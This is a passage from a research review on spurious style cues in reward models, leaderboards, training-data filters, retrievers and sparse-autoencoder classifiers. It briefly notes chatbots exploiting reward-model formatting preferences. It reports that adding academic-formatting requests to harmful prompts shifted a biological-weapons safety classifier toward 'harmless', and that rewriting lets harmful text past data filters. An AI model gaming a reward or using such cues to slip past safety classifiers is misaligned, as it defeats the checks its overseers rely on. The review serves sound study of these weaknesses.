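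Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. Training discouraged the quality output from correlating with the amount of bold text and the number of lists. The preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists reduced the bias as much, but it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on those questions from 71.4% to 64.4%.

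In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present a method that doesn't require retraining. They measured five features in 500 examples: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the overlap between the answer's words and the question's. They then looked for the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so the activations are the same for every answer.

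In the main example, FsfairX gave a higher score to a long answer with bold text that attributed autumn colours to an invented "autumn hormone" than to a short, correct one. The intervention reversed the order, but the original gap was only 0.016, a 50.4% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, so a very small change in the scores was enough.

The changes in benchmark accuracy were also small. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. It rose by one point where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks and fell by 0.7 points where it had fewer paragraphs. Accuracy didn't change for bold text, but that set seems to contain only a handful of pairs. Subtracting 0.001 points per character, a much cruder method, raised accuracy to 85.1% where the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% where the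 better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids this trade-off. For FsfairX, this is partly because it adjusted only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons.

The chatbots trained with the adjusted reward models improved on some measures. A Llama 3 chatbot trained with the adjusted FsfairX won 51.2% of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 49.7%, but its answers were only 1% shorter.

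### Testing an explanation in both directions

All these methods start from a list of suspected features. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest the features instead. The model is given two answers, labeled by which got the higher reward, and proposes reasons for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes only if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

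In one test, the prompt asked which of three animals were predators and which were prey. Adding bullet points or labels to the worse answer raised its reward by 1.21, and removing them from the better answer lowered its reward by 0.78, so the explanation that the reward model favored this formatting passed. He and colleagues used both passing and failing explanations to train the explainer further. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations then passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. If irrelevant edits raised or lowered the reward at random, a quarter would pass by chance.

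Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against a rewriter that always tidies the text, because tidying would help the first edit raise the reward but stop the second from lowering it. The test is weaker when an edit makes other changes that push the reward in the same direction. In one published example, an edit to an answer to "Why are waves always on land?" was meant to add a question asking which type of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The reward rose by 2.5 points, and nobody can tell how much of that came from the deletion. Two language models still rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for leaving everything else unchanged.

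He and colleagues grouped the explanations for one reward model into six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own context. They retrained three reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features. One of them, FsfairX, went from 70.2% to 77.8% on a test of resistance to such tricks. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

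### Style control on a public leaderboard

Human votes can favour formatting too. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole chatbots, giving each one a strength β that best explains its wins and losses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added four style terms, for length in tokens and for the number of lists, headers and bold passages:

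$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Bigr), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\right).$$

Here *f* is the length or count for each answer, and γ is the regression weight for that kind of difference. Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative to the two answers' total. Before normalisation, a difference of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

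| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length and markup | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markup only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest weight. One extra unit of length on its normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists would raise it to 51%. Lists seemed to matter more when the regression left out length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

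With all four terms included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the top model stayed the same. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and controlling for markup alone moved it up eight. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headers.

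LMSYS warns that these results are observational. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers, and the explanation may make those answers better. The regression would then attribute some of that quality to length and rank the chatbot too low. The weights may also not apply to other uses. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard.

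### When formatting is part of a good answer

Many people would object to calling any of this a bias. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and reward models learn from human preferences, so formatting that people really prefer is part of what the label means and not a shortcut. The results on structure support this view. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference for lists as ideal, but a reward model with that preference would have disagreed with the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test much more often than the unrepaired models did.

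The objection is weaker for length, because those people preferred the shorter answers. Even for structure, it supports lists only where people want them. The test used short, single-sentence questions, so a preference for lists in those answers is little evidence that people would want them in a letter of condolence. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a chatbot can exploit a real preference, because training keeps increasing whatever raises the reward most easily.

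Human preference is also an imperfect guide to quality. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, judges comparing deliberately flawed answers sometimes rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reward model trained on such judgements could match human preferences and still score a well-presented answer with factual errors above a less polished but accurate one.

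## Wikipedia style in filters that choose training text

Quality filters score web pages to decide which ones a language model will be trained on, much as reward models later score a chatbot's answers. If a filter relies on a page's style, it can shape the training data without anyone noticing, because nobody can read the billions of pages it accepts and rejects.

### From a punctuation rule to a learned score

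Early filters explicitly selected text by its surface form. C4, a widely used collection of web text, kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark, such as a full stop. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) points out that this rule discarded headings because they don't end in full stops. That is true of most headings, but the rule would have kept "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." from Freeburg's copy of *Moby-Dick*. The creators of The Pile, a later collection, called the rule "too aggressive".

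However, when Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules separately in *The FineWeb Datasets*, this one improved a model's score on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, more than any other. It also removed about 30% of all tokens. For their own collection, FineWeb, they chose a milder rule, which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation.

Other filters learned from examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages and keep the pages that score highest. The RedPajama team trained its classifier to recognise pages of Wikipedia's standard, so a bias towards Wikipedia's style is to be expected.

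FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses a filter with a different aim, which is to find pages with educational value. Penedo and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. *Label.* A large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, read 460,000 web pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion the page met.
2. *Imitate.* A small embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers *e*(*x*), and a linear regression learned to predict the large model's score from them.
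3. *Filter.* The small classifier scored all of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues rounded each score to a whole number and dropped every page below 3.

The filter therefore keeps a page *x* if

$$\mathrm{round}\bigl(w \cdot e(x) + b\bigr) \ge 3,$$

which means that a raw score of about 2.5 is enough. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A model trained on them scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33% for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb, and 57% on ARC, up from 46%. The filter clearly selects something useful, at least for tests of school and academic knowledge.

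### Rewriting 100,000 pages

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether style alone could change such a filter's decision. They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each of 100,000 random FineWeb documents as a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and two similar filters from Nvidia.

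The last column of the table gives the share of documents that scored 2 or less in their original form but reached the threshold of 3 after rewriting.

| Filter | Mean, original | Mean, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6% and reports "over 7%" only for the Mixtral filter. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text, although that 9% is a share of tokens, not documents.

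FineWeb-Edu's filter had the smallest rise in mean score but admitted more rewritten documents than the Nemotron filter. It also admitted about 1% of them at a stricter threshold of 4, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider the worst result of the three. The three results are not fully independent, because all the filters use the same embedding model.

In one published example, a customer's chatty, first-person review of a chocolate and rose tea scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and calls the customer "a user", scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds that to 3, so the rewritten review would enter the training data. Rewriting a blog post that invited readers to reply to a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low to pass. A lesson on binary code, already written for teachers, scored 4.17 before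 rewriting and 4.15 after.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 subject areas, sampled 20,000 documents from each and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's filter. The average score rose in every area.

### Wikipedia style or tidier prose?

The filters respond to the rewriting, but the experiment had no control rewrite, so it doesn't establish that Wikipedia's style is the reason. As a control, Qwen could have rewritten the tea review as a tidier review, still chatty and in the first person. If its score had risen just as much, the filter would be responding to clean prose rather than to the encyclopedic tone. A control would also show how many documents cross the threshold after any rewrite, as the placebo edits did for line breaks.

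The rewriter may also have changed more than the style, as rewriters of chatbot answers do. The haiku post suggested a way to "make it a bit more fun", which Qwen changed to making "the activity more engaging", a phrase that sounds like a lesson plan. Qwen also added a sentence to the end of the binary-code lesson recommending it to educators. A filter for educational value might well react to such words in any style.

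Research on rewriting web pages as training data used other scorers, but it suggests that tidying a page may be enough to raise its score with some of them. The rewriter in *RePro* (2025) is meant to preserve a page's style, structure and genre, yet its output ranked higher on a different quality score. It also removed navigation text and clarified gaps in the logic. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a language model raised the average score of 1,000 documents from 3.28 to 4.10 by rephrasing them and to 4.04 by reformatting them.

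The evidence for FineWeb-Edu's own filter points the other way. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, used it to score the output of more than 80 rewriting experiments, and the average score fell in most of them. The filter gave lower scores to tables, FAQs and maths problems. Another filter, from the DCLM collection, gave higher scores to the rewritten text in nearly every experiment. So rewriting a page with a language model does not by itself raise its FineWeb-Edu score, and the format matters. But these experiments are not the missing control either, because the rewrites changed the pages far more than a change of tone would, and many of the source pages already scored 4 or 5, which left little room for improvement.

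Even if style is the cause, it is not entirely a shortcut, because the labels depend partly on style. The instructions to Llama associate the second point with disorganised, incoherent writing and require a "clear and consistent writing style" for the fourth. A page that becomes clearer can therefore deserve a higher score. The tea review's score is still not justified, because the third point requires key concepts from a school curriculum and the rewrite contains none.

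### Errors inherited from the labels

The small classifier learned from scores given by Llama 3.1 70B, so it may have copied the larger model's mistakes. To check the labels, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents, using the same instructions the large model had received. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that many of the filters' faults come from the labels.

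A rise in a filter's score after rewriting has two possible sources. If *s* is the small classifier's score, *t* is the score the large model would give, and Δ is the change from the original to the rewritten version, then

$$\Delta s = \Delta t + \Delta(s - t).$$

Suppose the large model gives a tea review 1 point and its rewrite 2, while the small classifier gives them 1.0 and 2.5. The small classifier's score rises by 1.5, of which 1.0 is inherited from the large model and 0.5 is the small classifier's own error. Training it to imitate the large model more closely would remove only the 0.5.

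Attribution can't identify the bias that the small classifier inherited from Llama's labels. It might show that a heading or an impersonal phrase raised a page's score, but it can't show what score the page deserved. The usual accuracy test can't reveal this bias either. FineWeb-Edu's filter had an F1 of 82% at the threshold of 3, but Penedo and colleagues measured this against Llama's labels, so a classifier that copied Llama's bias would do better on the test than one that corrected it. Finding the bias requires a judgement independent of Llama, such as a human rating.

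The human ratings are weaker evidence of a style bias than they seem. They show that the large model gave higher scores than the students did, but it could do this for every page, regardless of style. A style bias would make the gap wider for the Wikipedia version of a page than for the original, and the average of 0.77 doesn't show whether it is. Having the large model score both versions of a few thousand pages would test this more directly, by measuring Δ*t*.

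The choice of documents probably widened the gap too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz started from the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then picked equal numbers at each of the large model's scores. High scores are rare among web pages, so this sample has far more of them than a random one would, and some will be high only by chance, so a second rater would not repeat them. As a rough illustration, suppose the average page deserves 1.2, the sample averages 2.5, and two equally generous raters have a correlation of 0.8. The second rater's average would then be about 0.26 lower than the first's even without bias, which would account for about a third of the 0.77 gap. The labels are probably inflated, but by less than 0.77, and how much of the inflation is due to style remains unknown.

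### Would the rewritten pages do any harm?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use the weakness to get harmful text past a filter. This seems possible because rewriting a page takes one short prompt. But letting rewritten pages into the training data is not always a failure.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained small language models on rewritten web pages and tested them on 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter had scored 4 or 5 averaged 11.82. When Wikipedia-style paraphrases of such pages made up half the training data, the average was 13.14. Even pages that had scored 0 or 1 were useful after a language model rewrote them as tutorials. Mixing these tutorials equally with the high-scoring pages gave an average of 12.99. Ordinary web text from DCLM beat both mixtures,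 averaging 13.77.

Tables and maths problems made even better training data, with averages of 14.83 and 15.31, although FineWeb-Edu's filter marks them down. Across Hugging Face's experiments, the filter's score for the rewritten text had almost no correlation with the trained model's performance (−0.08). The filter was built for pages written by people, and its scores are evidently of little use for rewritten ones.

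The more ordinary risk is that the filter rejects useful pages because they are informal, such as a good explanation in a forum post. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than one trained on FineWeb, but was worse at predicting Reddit posts. A preference for encyclopedic style could explain this, but so could a filter that works properly, because educational pages resemble Wikipedia in subject as well as tone. Nobody in these studies retrained a filter with style held constant, so we don't know how much style bias harms the final model.

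### Search models that favour some documents

Retrievers, the models that find documents for a search query, may have a similar preference. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, report that three leading retrievers favour documents that look relevant before anyone has asked a question. They trained a logistic regression on one retriever's document embeddings, without the queries, to distinguish documents labelled relevant in its training data from the others. The resulting probability is a document's *relevance prior*. They then measured how easily each retriever found a document *d* across the set *Q* of queries it really answered:

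$$F(d) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{p_q},$$

where *p* is the document's rank in the results, and a rank below 100th counts as zero. A document that comes first for one query and fourth for another scores 0.625.

On most datasets, documents with a higher prior were easier to find. Their subjects or length might explain this, so Valentini and colleagues also matched high-prior and low-prior Wikipedia paragraphs on such features and had a language model write queries for them. The retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs more easily. The gap was much smaller for BM25, an older method that matches words and is not trained on relevance labels.

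None of this tested style directly. A language model described the favoured documents as clean, objective and educational after comparing high-prior and low-prior web pages. A second language model used that description to sort new pages into the two groups with 69.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Among answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the favoured texts were theoretical and the others were practical step-by-step guides, so they differed in content as much as in style. Valentini and colleagues describe the results on real datasets as an association, not a demonstrated cause.

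To get causal evidence, they planted a cue by putting the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. They then trained two small retrievers on this set. In the test, half of the relevant documents had the string, and the retrievers had more trouble finding the half without it. Retrievers trained with the string on half of the relevant documents and half of the others showed no such effect.

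In the real datasets, the preference probably comes from how people collected the labels. In MIRACL, for example, annotators wrote questions from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the paragraphs labelled relevant were often self-contained introductions. Even if all the labels are correct, a retriever trained on them can learn to favour introductions, because annotators rarely wrote questions about paragraphs from the middle of an article.

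## Punctuation and formatting requests found with sparse autoencoders

Valentini and colleagues could measure which documents a retriever favoured, but they needed a language model to describe what those documents had in common. Researchers can also find unsuspected cues with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features activate on something a person can recognise, such as sports statistics or the end of a sentence.

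### From activations to named features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) analyses a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. At the layer studied, the model represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each number alone is hard to interpret because it usually rises for several unrelated reasons. The autoencoder converts the vector into 6,144 feature values, at most 8 of which can be above zero for any one token.

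If *x* is the activation vector, the encoder computes the feature values *f*, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices *W* and the vectors *b* in training, and σ is often a function that turns negative values into zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training usually minimises

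$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most feature values to zero. Kerrigan and colleagues enforce sparsity more directly by allowing only 8 features to be active at once.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so their features have no names. Researchers name a feature by finding what the passages that activate it have in common. There are thousands of features, too many to do by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) also tests these descriptions. A language model reads a description and predicts how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual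 activations.

Some descriptions are still wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that recognised references to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, though its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Others are too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the test documents follows "Hello", a description that mentions only "Tom" gets a perfect score.

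### Reading a classifier through its features

A linear classifier can use feature values in place of raw activations. Its score for a text is

$$s = c + \sum_j w_j f_j,$$

where *f* is now a feature's value for the whole text, such as its value at the last token or its highest value at any token. Suppose a detector of machine-written text gives a weight of 1.5 to "full stop at the end" and −1 to "first-person pronoun", and *c* is zero. A text with values of 2 and 1 for these features scores 3 − 1 = 2, which is an 88% probability that a machine wrote it. Without the full stop it would score −1, or 27%.

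For a classifier that doesn't use sparse autoencoder features, Kerrigan and colleagues rank the features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them. A developer can look up, for example, which feature is most associated with mistaking science news for business news. This is only a correlation, so someone still has to test whether the feature causes the error.

### Texts that end in a space

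Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features make better classifiers than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Most experiments used only the last token of each text. One task was to distinguish texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

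The researchers then counted which tokens ended the texts in the dataset. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The space is probably left over from collecting or cleaning the human texts, since writers have little reason to end with one. A probe that reads only the last token is especially exposed to this cue.

An ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations led to the same discovery. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens from The Pile, it gave its highest scores to punctuation. They already knew the answer by then, and someone who didn't might not have recognized why the punctuation mattered. They also point out that the regression can reveal only its single most relevant pattern, while a feature classifier can reveal several. Counting final characters would have been quicker than either method, but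 a researcher would first have had to think of checking them.

The count shows that the cue is in the data, and the regression's high scores on punctuation suggest that it uses the cue. Trimming the trailing spaces and scoring the texts again would show how much its accuracy depends on them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the case as a correlation that may not generalise, and proposes looking for pairs of features that occur together in unlabelled text, which might expose a cue before anyone trains a classifier.

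Kantamneni and colleagues found other suspicious features. One that responded to strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.782. But such features were not the main reason their probes failed on new kinds of text. On three tasks with large failures, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best ones. Keeping just one feature raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the AUC had dropped. (For the third task, the paper reports a gain of 0.077 but interprets it as a loss, so there is probably a misprint.)

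One of these tasks was to recognise sentences containing "living room". The best feature responded to the English phrase but not the French one, so its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. A person screening out irrelevant features would have kept this one because it looked relevant to the task.

### A feature that counted towards "harmless"

A formatting cue also turned up in a safety classifier. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an October 2024 Anthropic research note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

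The classifier was trained on synthetic prompts. One feature, active on requests for academic formatting, often had a large negative weight, so it counted towards "harmless". Such requests don't seem relevant to whether a prompt is harmful. In three synthetic datasets the feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of its activity was in harmless ones, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its data. Perhaps the harmless prompts more often imitated students and researchers asking for help with a paper.

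Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Its performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets, so several of them must have shared the cue. Testing on another synthetic dataset therefore might not have exposed the shortcut. Performance stayed about the same on the human dataset. If the shortcut had caused many errors there, removing it should have helped. Human prompts may seldom contain such requests, or the retrained classifier may have found a substitute.

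Adding formatting requests to harmful prompts changed the predictions of both the feature classifier and one trained on raw activations, which is the better evidence that the classifiers used the cue.

Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked best on the synthetic datasets, while using only the last token worked best on the human one. The first method gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these extra features may let the classifier overfit the synthetic data, and that spurious correlations may add to the problem.

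They consider features particularly well suited to finding such correlations, because raw activations are not interpretable. The regression that found the punctuation cue weakens that claim, at least for a cue as simple as a full stop. A list of high-scoring tokens might not have revealed the formatting request, because such a request can be worded in many ways.

### SHIFT: letting a person remove features

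Bricken and colleagues removed one feature. SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), removes every feature that a person judges irrelevant to the task. It has four steps:

1. *Score.* Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. *Judge.* Have a person look at the passages that activate each important feature and decide whether it is relevant.
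3. *Remove.* Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the language model.
4. *Retrain.* If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data, using the altered activations.

The first step applies occlusion to features instead of words, measuring how much the classifier's error changes when a feature is set to zero. Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with a version of integrated gradients.

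They tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn gender or profession equally well. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 67 features mattered to the classifier, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table shows accuracy at recognising the profession, overall and for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy.

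| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Removing the same number of random features had no effect, so the human judgements about which features to remove mattered.

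The usual objection is that this task was too easy. Single words such as "he" and "she" reveal gender, and deleting them from the biographies before training also works well, without an autoencoder. In an online discussion in 2025, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Marks still considers it impressive that SHIFT can remove a known cue without any labelled examples that separate the cue from the real task, but says it may not be especially useful for discovering the cue. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice, because people could put the same effort into creating such examples.

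That doubt seems justified for most formatting cues, because a line of code can collapse line breaks or delete a header. SHIFT is more useful when a cue can be worded in many ways, as academic formatting requests can.

SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT called Spurious Correlation Removal. This test removes the features most associated with an unwanted attribute, without human review, and scores the autoencoder by how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that at the usual setting of ten features, the score got worse during training for two of four autoencoders. With 500 features removed, trained autoencoders scored worse than untrained ones. These results are a reason to distrust the benchmark, but they are little evidence about SHIFT with a human judge.

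### Do attribution scores find the features that matter?

SHIFT starts with an estimate of which features matter, and a wrong estimate could lead the person to examine the wrong ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested such estimates in October 2026. They trained a small neural network on features from GPT-2 Small to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then scored 116 features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

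The three methods' rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The scores correlated with the size of this shift at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with its direction ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

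Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they have found the right features, since related methods can share an error. With a linear probe, agreement is no evidence, because all three methods compute the same quantity, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average value. The probe's weights alone predicted the direction of the shift better than SHAP did, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.05, respectively.

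Some of the mismatch may have causes other than SHAP. The scores explain the small network's predictions, while the experiment measured GPT-2's choice of word, and GPT-2 may use the same features differently. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes another source of mismatch. In 213 of 548 cases with a non-negligible attribution score, the feature was never active at the final token. The probe read only that token, so setting the feature to zero implied no change in the probe's output.

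Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment. In 100 sentence pairs for each kind of edit, they either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above the others. It did so for insertions (AUC 0.792) but hardly at all for deletions (0.520). The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of them.

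Xie and Al-Moubayed think a deletion may change many features by amounts too small to detect. The two edits also differed in size and position. The inserted clause came at the end of the sentence, close to the token the scores describe, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

### Detectors built from features

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues also used features to build a detector of machine-written text in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained it on the COLING-2025 data, where Voznyuk and Grabovoy later found their line-break cue (Voznyuk is an author of both papers). Kuznetsov and colleagues also noticed odd formatting. Human texts often had a space before a comma, and GPT-4o had put double line breaks in almost every text.

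To see whether the detector relied on such oddities, the researchers looked for the features most sensitive to each one. They compared human texts with and without the oddity in three domains, and kept a feature only if it was among the ten most affected in each. Few of these features were also important to the detector, which suggests that it relied mostly on other things. But the search was strict enough to miss real cases. It found no feature for Markdown headings, although the researchers had already found some by hand, and none for repeated line breaks. The detector could still have used line breaks through features that respond to them in only some domains.

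Dugan and colleagues built detectors using only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7. The best one used the original Gemma-2-2B's activations and an autoencoder adapted to the detection data. Its F1 was 91.0% on familiar data and 92.2% on a new test set. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector, its F1 was 98.0% on the familiar data but 75.2% on the new set.

In a simpler version that used an unadapted autoencoder, the strongest features responded to text such as HTML code and software licence boilerplate. Dugan and colleagues suspect these features are shortcuts based on subject area. Yet this version scored 80.9% on the new test set, better than the fine-tuned model. A detector that uses a suspicious feature does not always fail, perhaps because new data can contain the same cue.

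Every detector they trained was almost perfect on academic peer reviews, so they inspected the features for shortcuts. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responded to a closing bracket followed by a full stop and was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 machine-written ones.

To check that the detectors used such features, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. The resulting change in a detector's score had a rank correlation with the feature's estimated importance of 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on the COLING data. The rewrites also shifted other features somewhat, so they were not perfectly controlled.

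Kantamneni and colleagues treated their punctuation feature as a spurious correlation. Dugan and colleagues reply that a detector may reasonably use a formatting quirk that appears consistently in machine-written text across contexts. This argument could justify using the double colons, which GPT-4o wrote itself, but probably not the trailing spaces. One check is coefficient retention, which *When Benchmarks Lie* uses to test whether a feature keeps its weight when one dataset is left out of training.

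## Dataset identity in classifiers of malicious prompts

Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, introduced coefficient retention in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper about classifiers that screen prompts sent to a language model. These classifiers should flag requests for harmful help and text meant to take control of an AI system. No single public dataset covers all of this, so developers pool many datasets, some containing only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones. The Enron corpus, for example, consists of e-mails from an energy company, all labelled harmless. A classifier that recognises an Enron e-mail by its layout labels it correctly without judging what it says.

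### What the source alone is worth

Fomin pooled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets wrapped every prompt in the same fixed instructions, so Fomin merged them for most tests. Six of the resulting 17 sources are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless and six are mixed. Two of the mixed sources are more than 90% malicious.

From these sizes and shares, we can calculate how well a classifier would do if it knew only each prompt's source. Its score for a prompt would be the malicious share of that source, so an Enron e-mail would score 0 and a prompt from a dataset that is 40% malicious would score 0.4. The AUC would be 0.974, and classifying prompts that score above 0.5 as malicious would give 90% accuracy.

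A prompt's source dataset is also easy to identify. Fomin trained a logistic regression on sparse autoencoder features to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it reached 96.6% accuracy in cross-validation. Always predicting the largest dataset would give about 14% accuracy.

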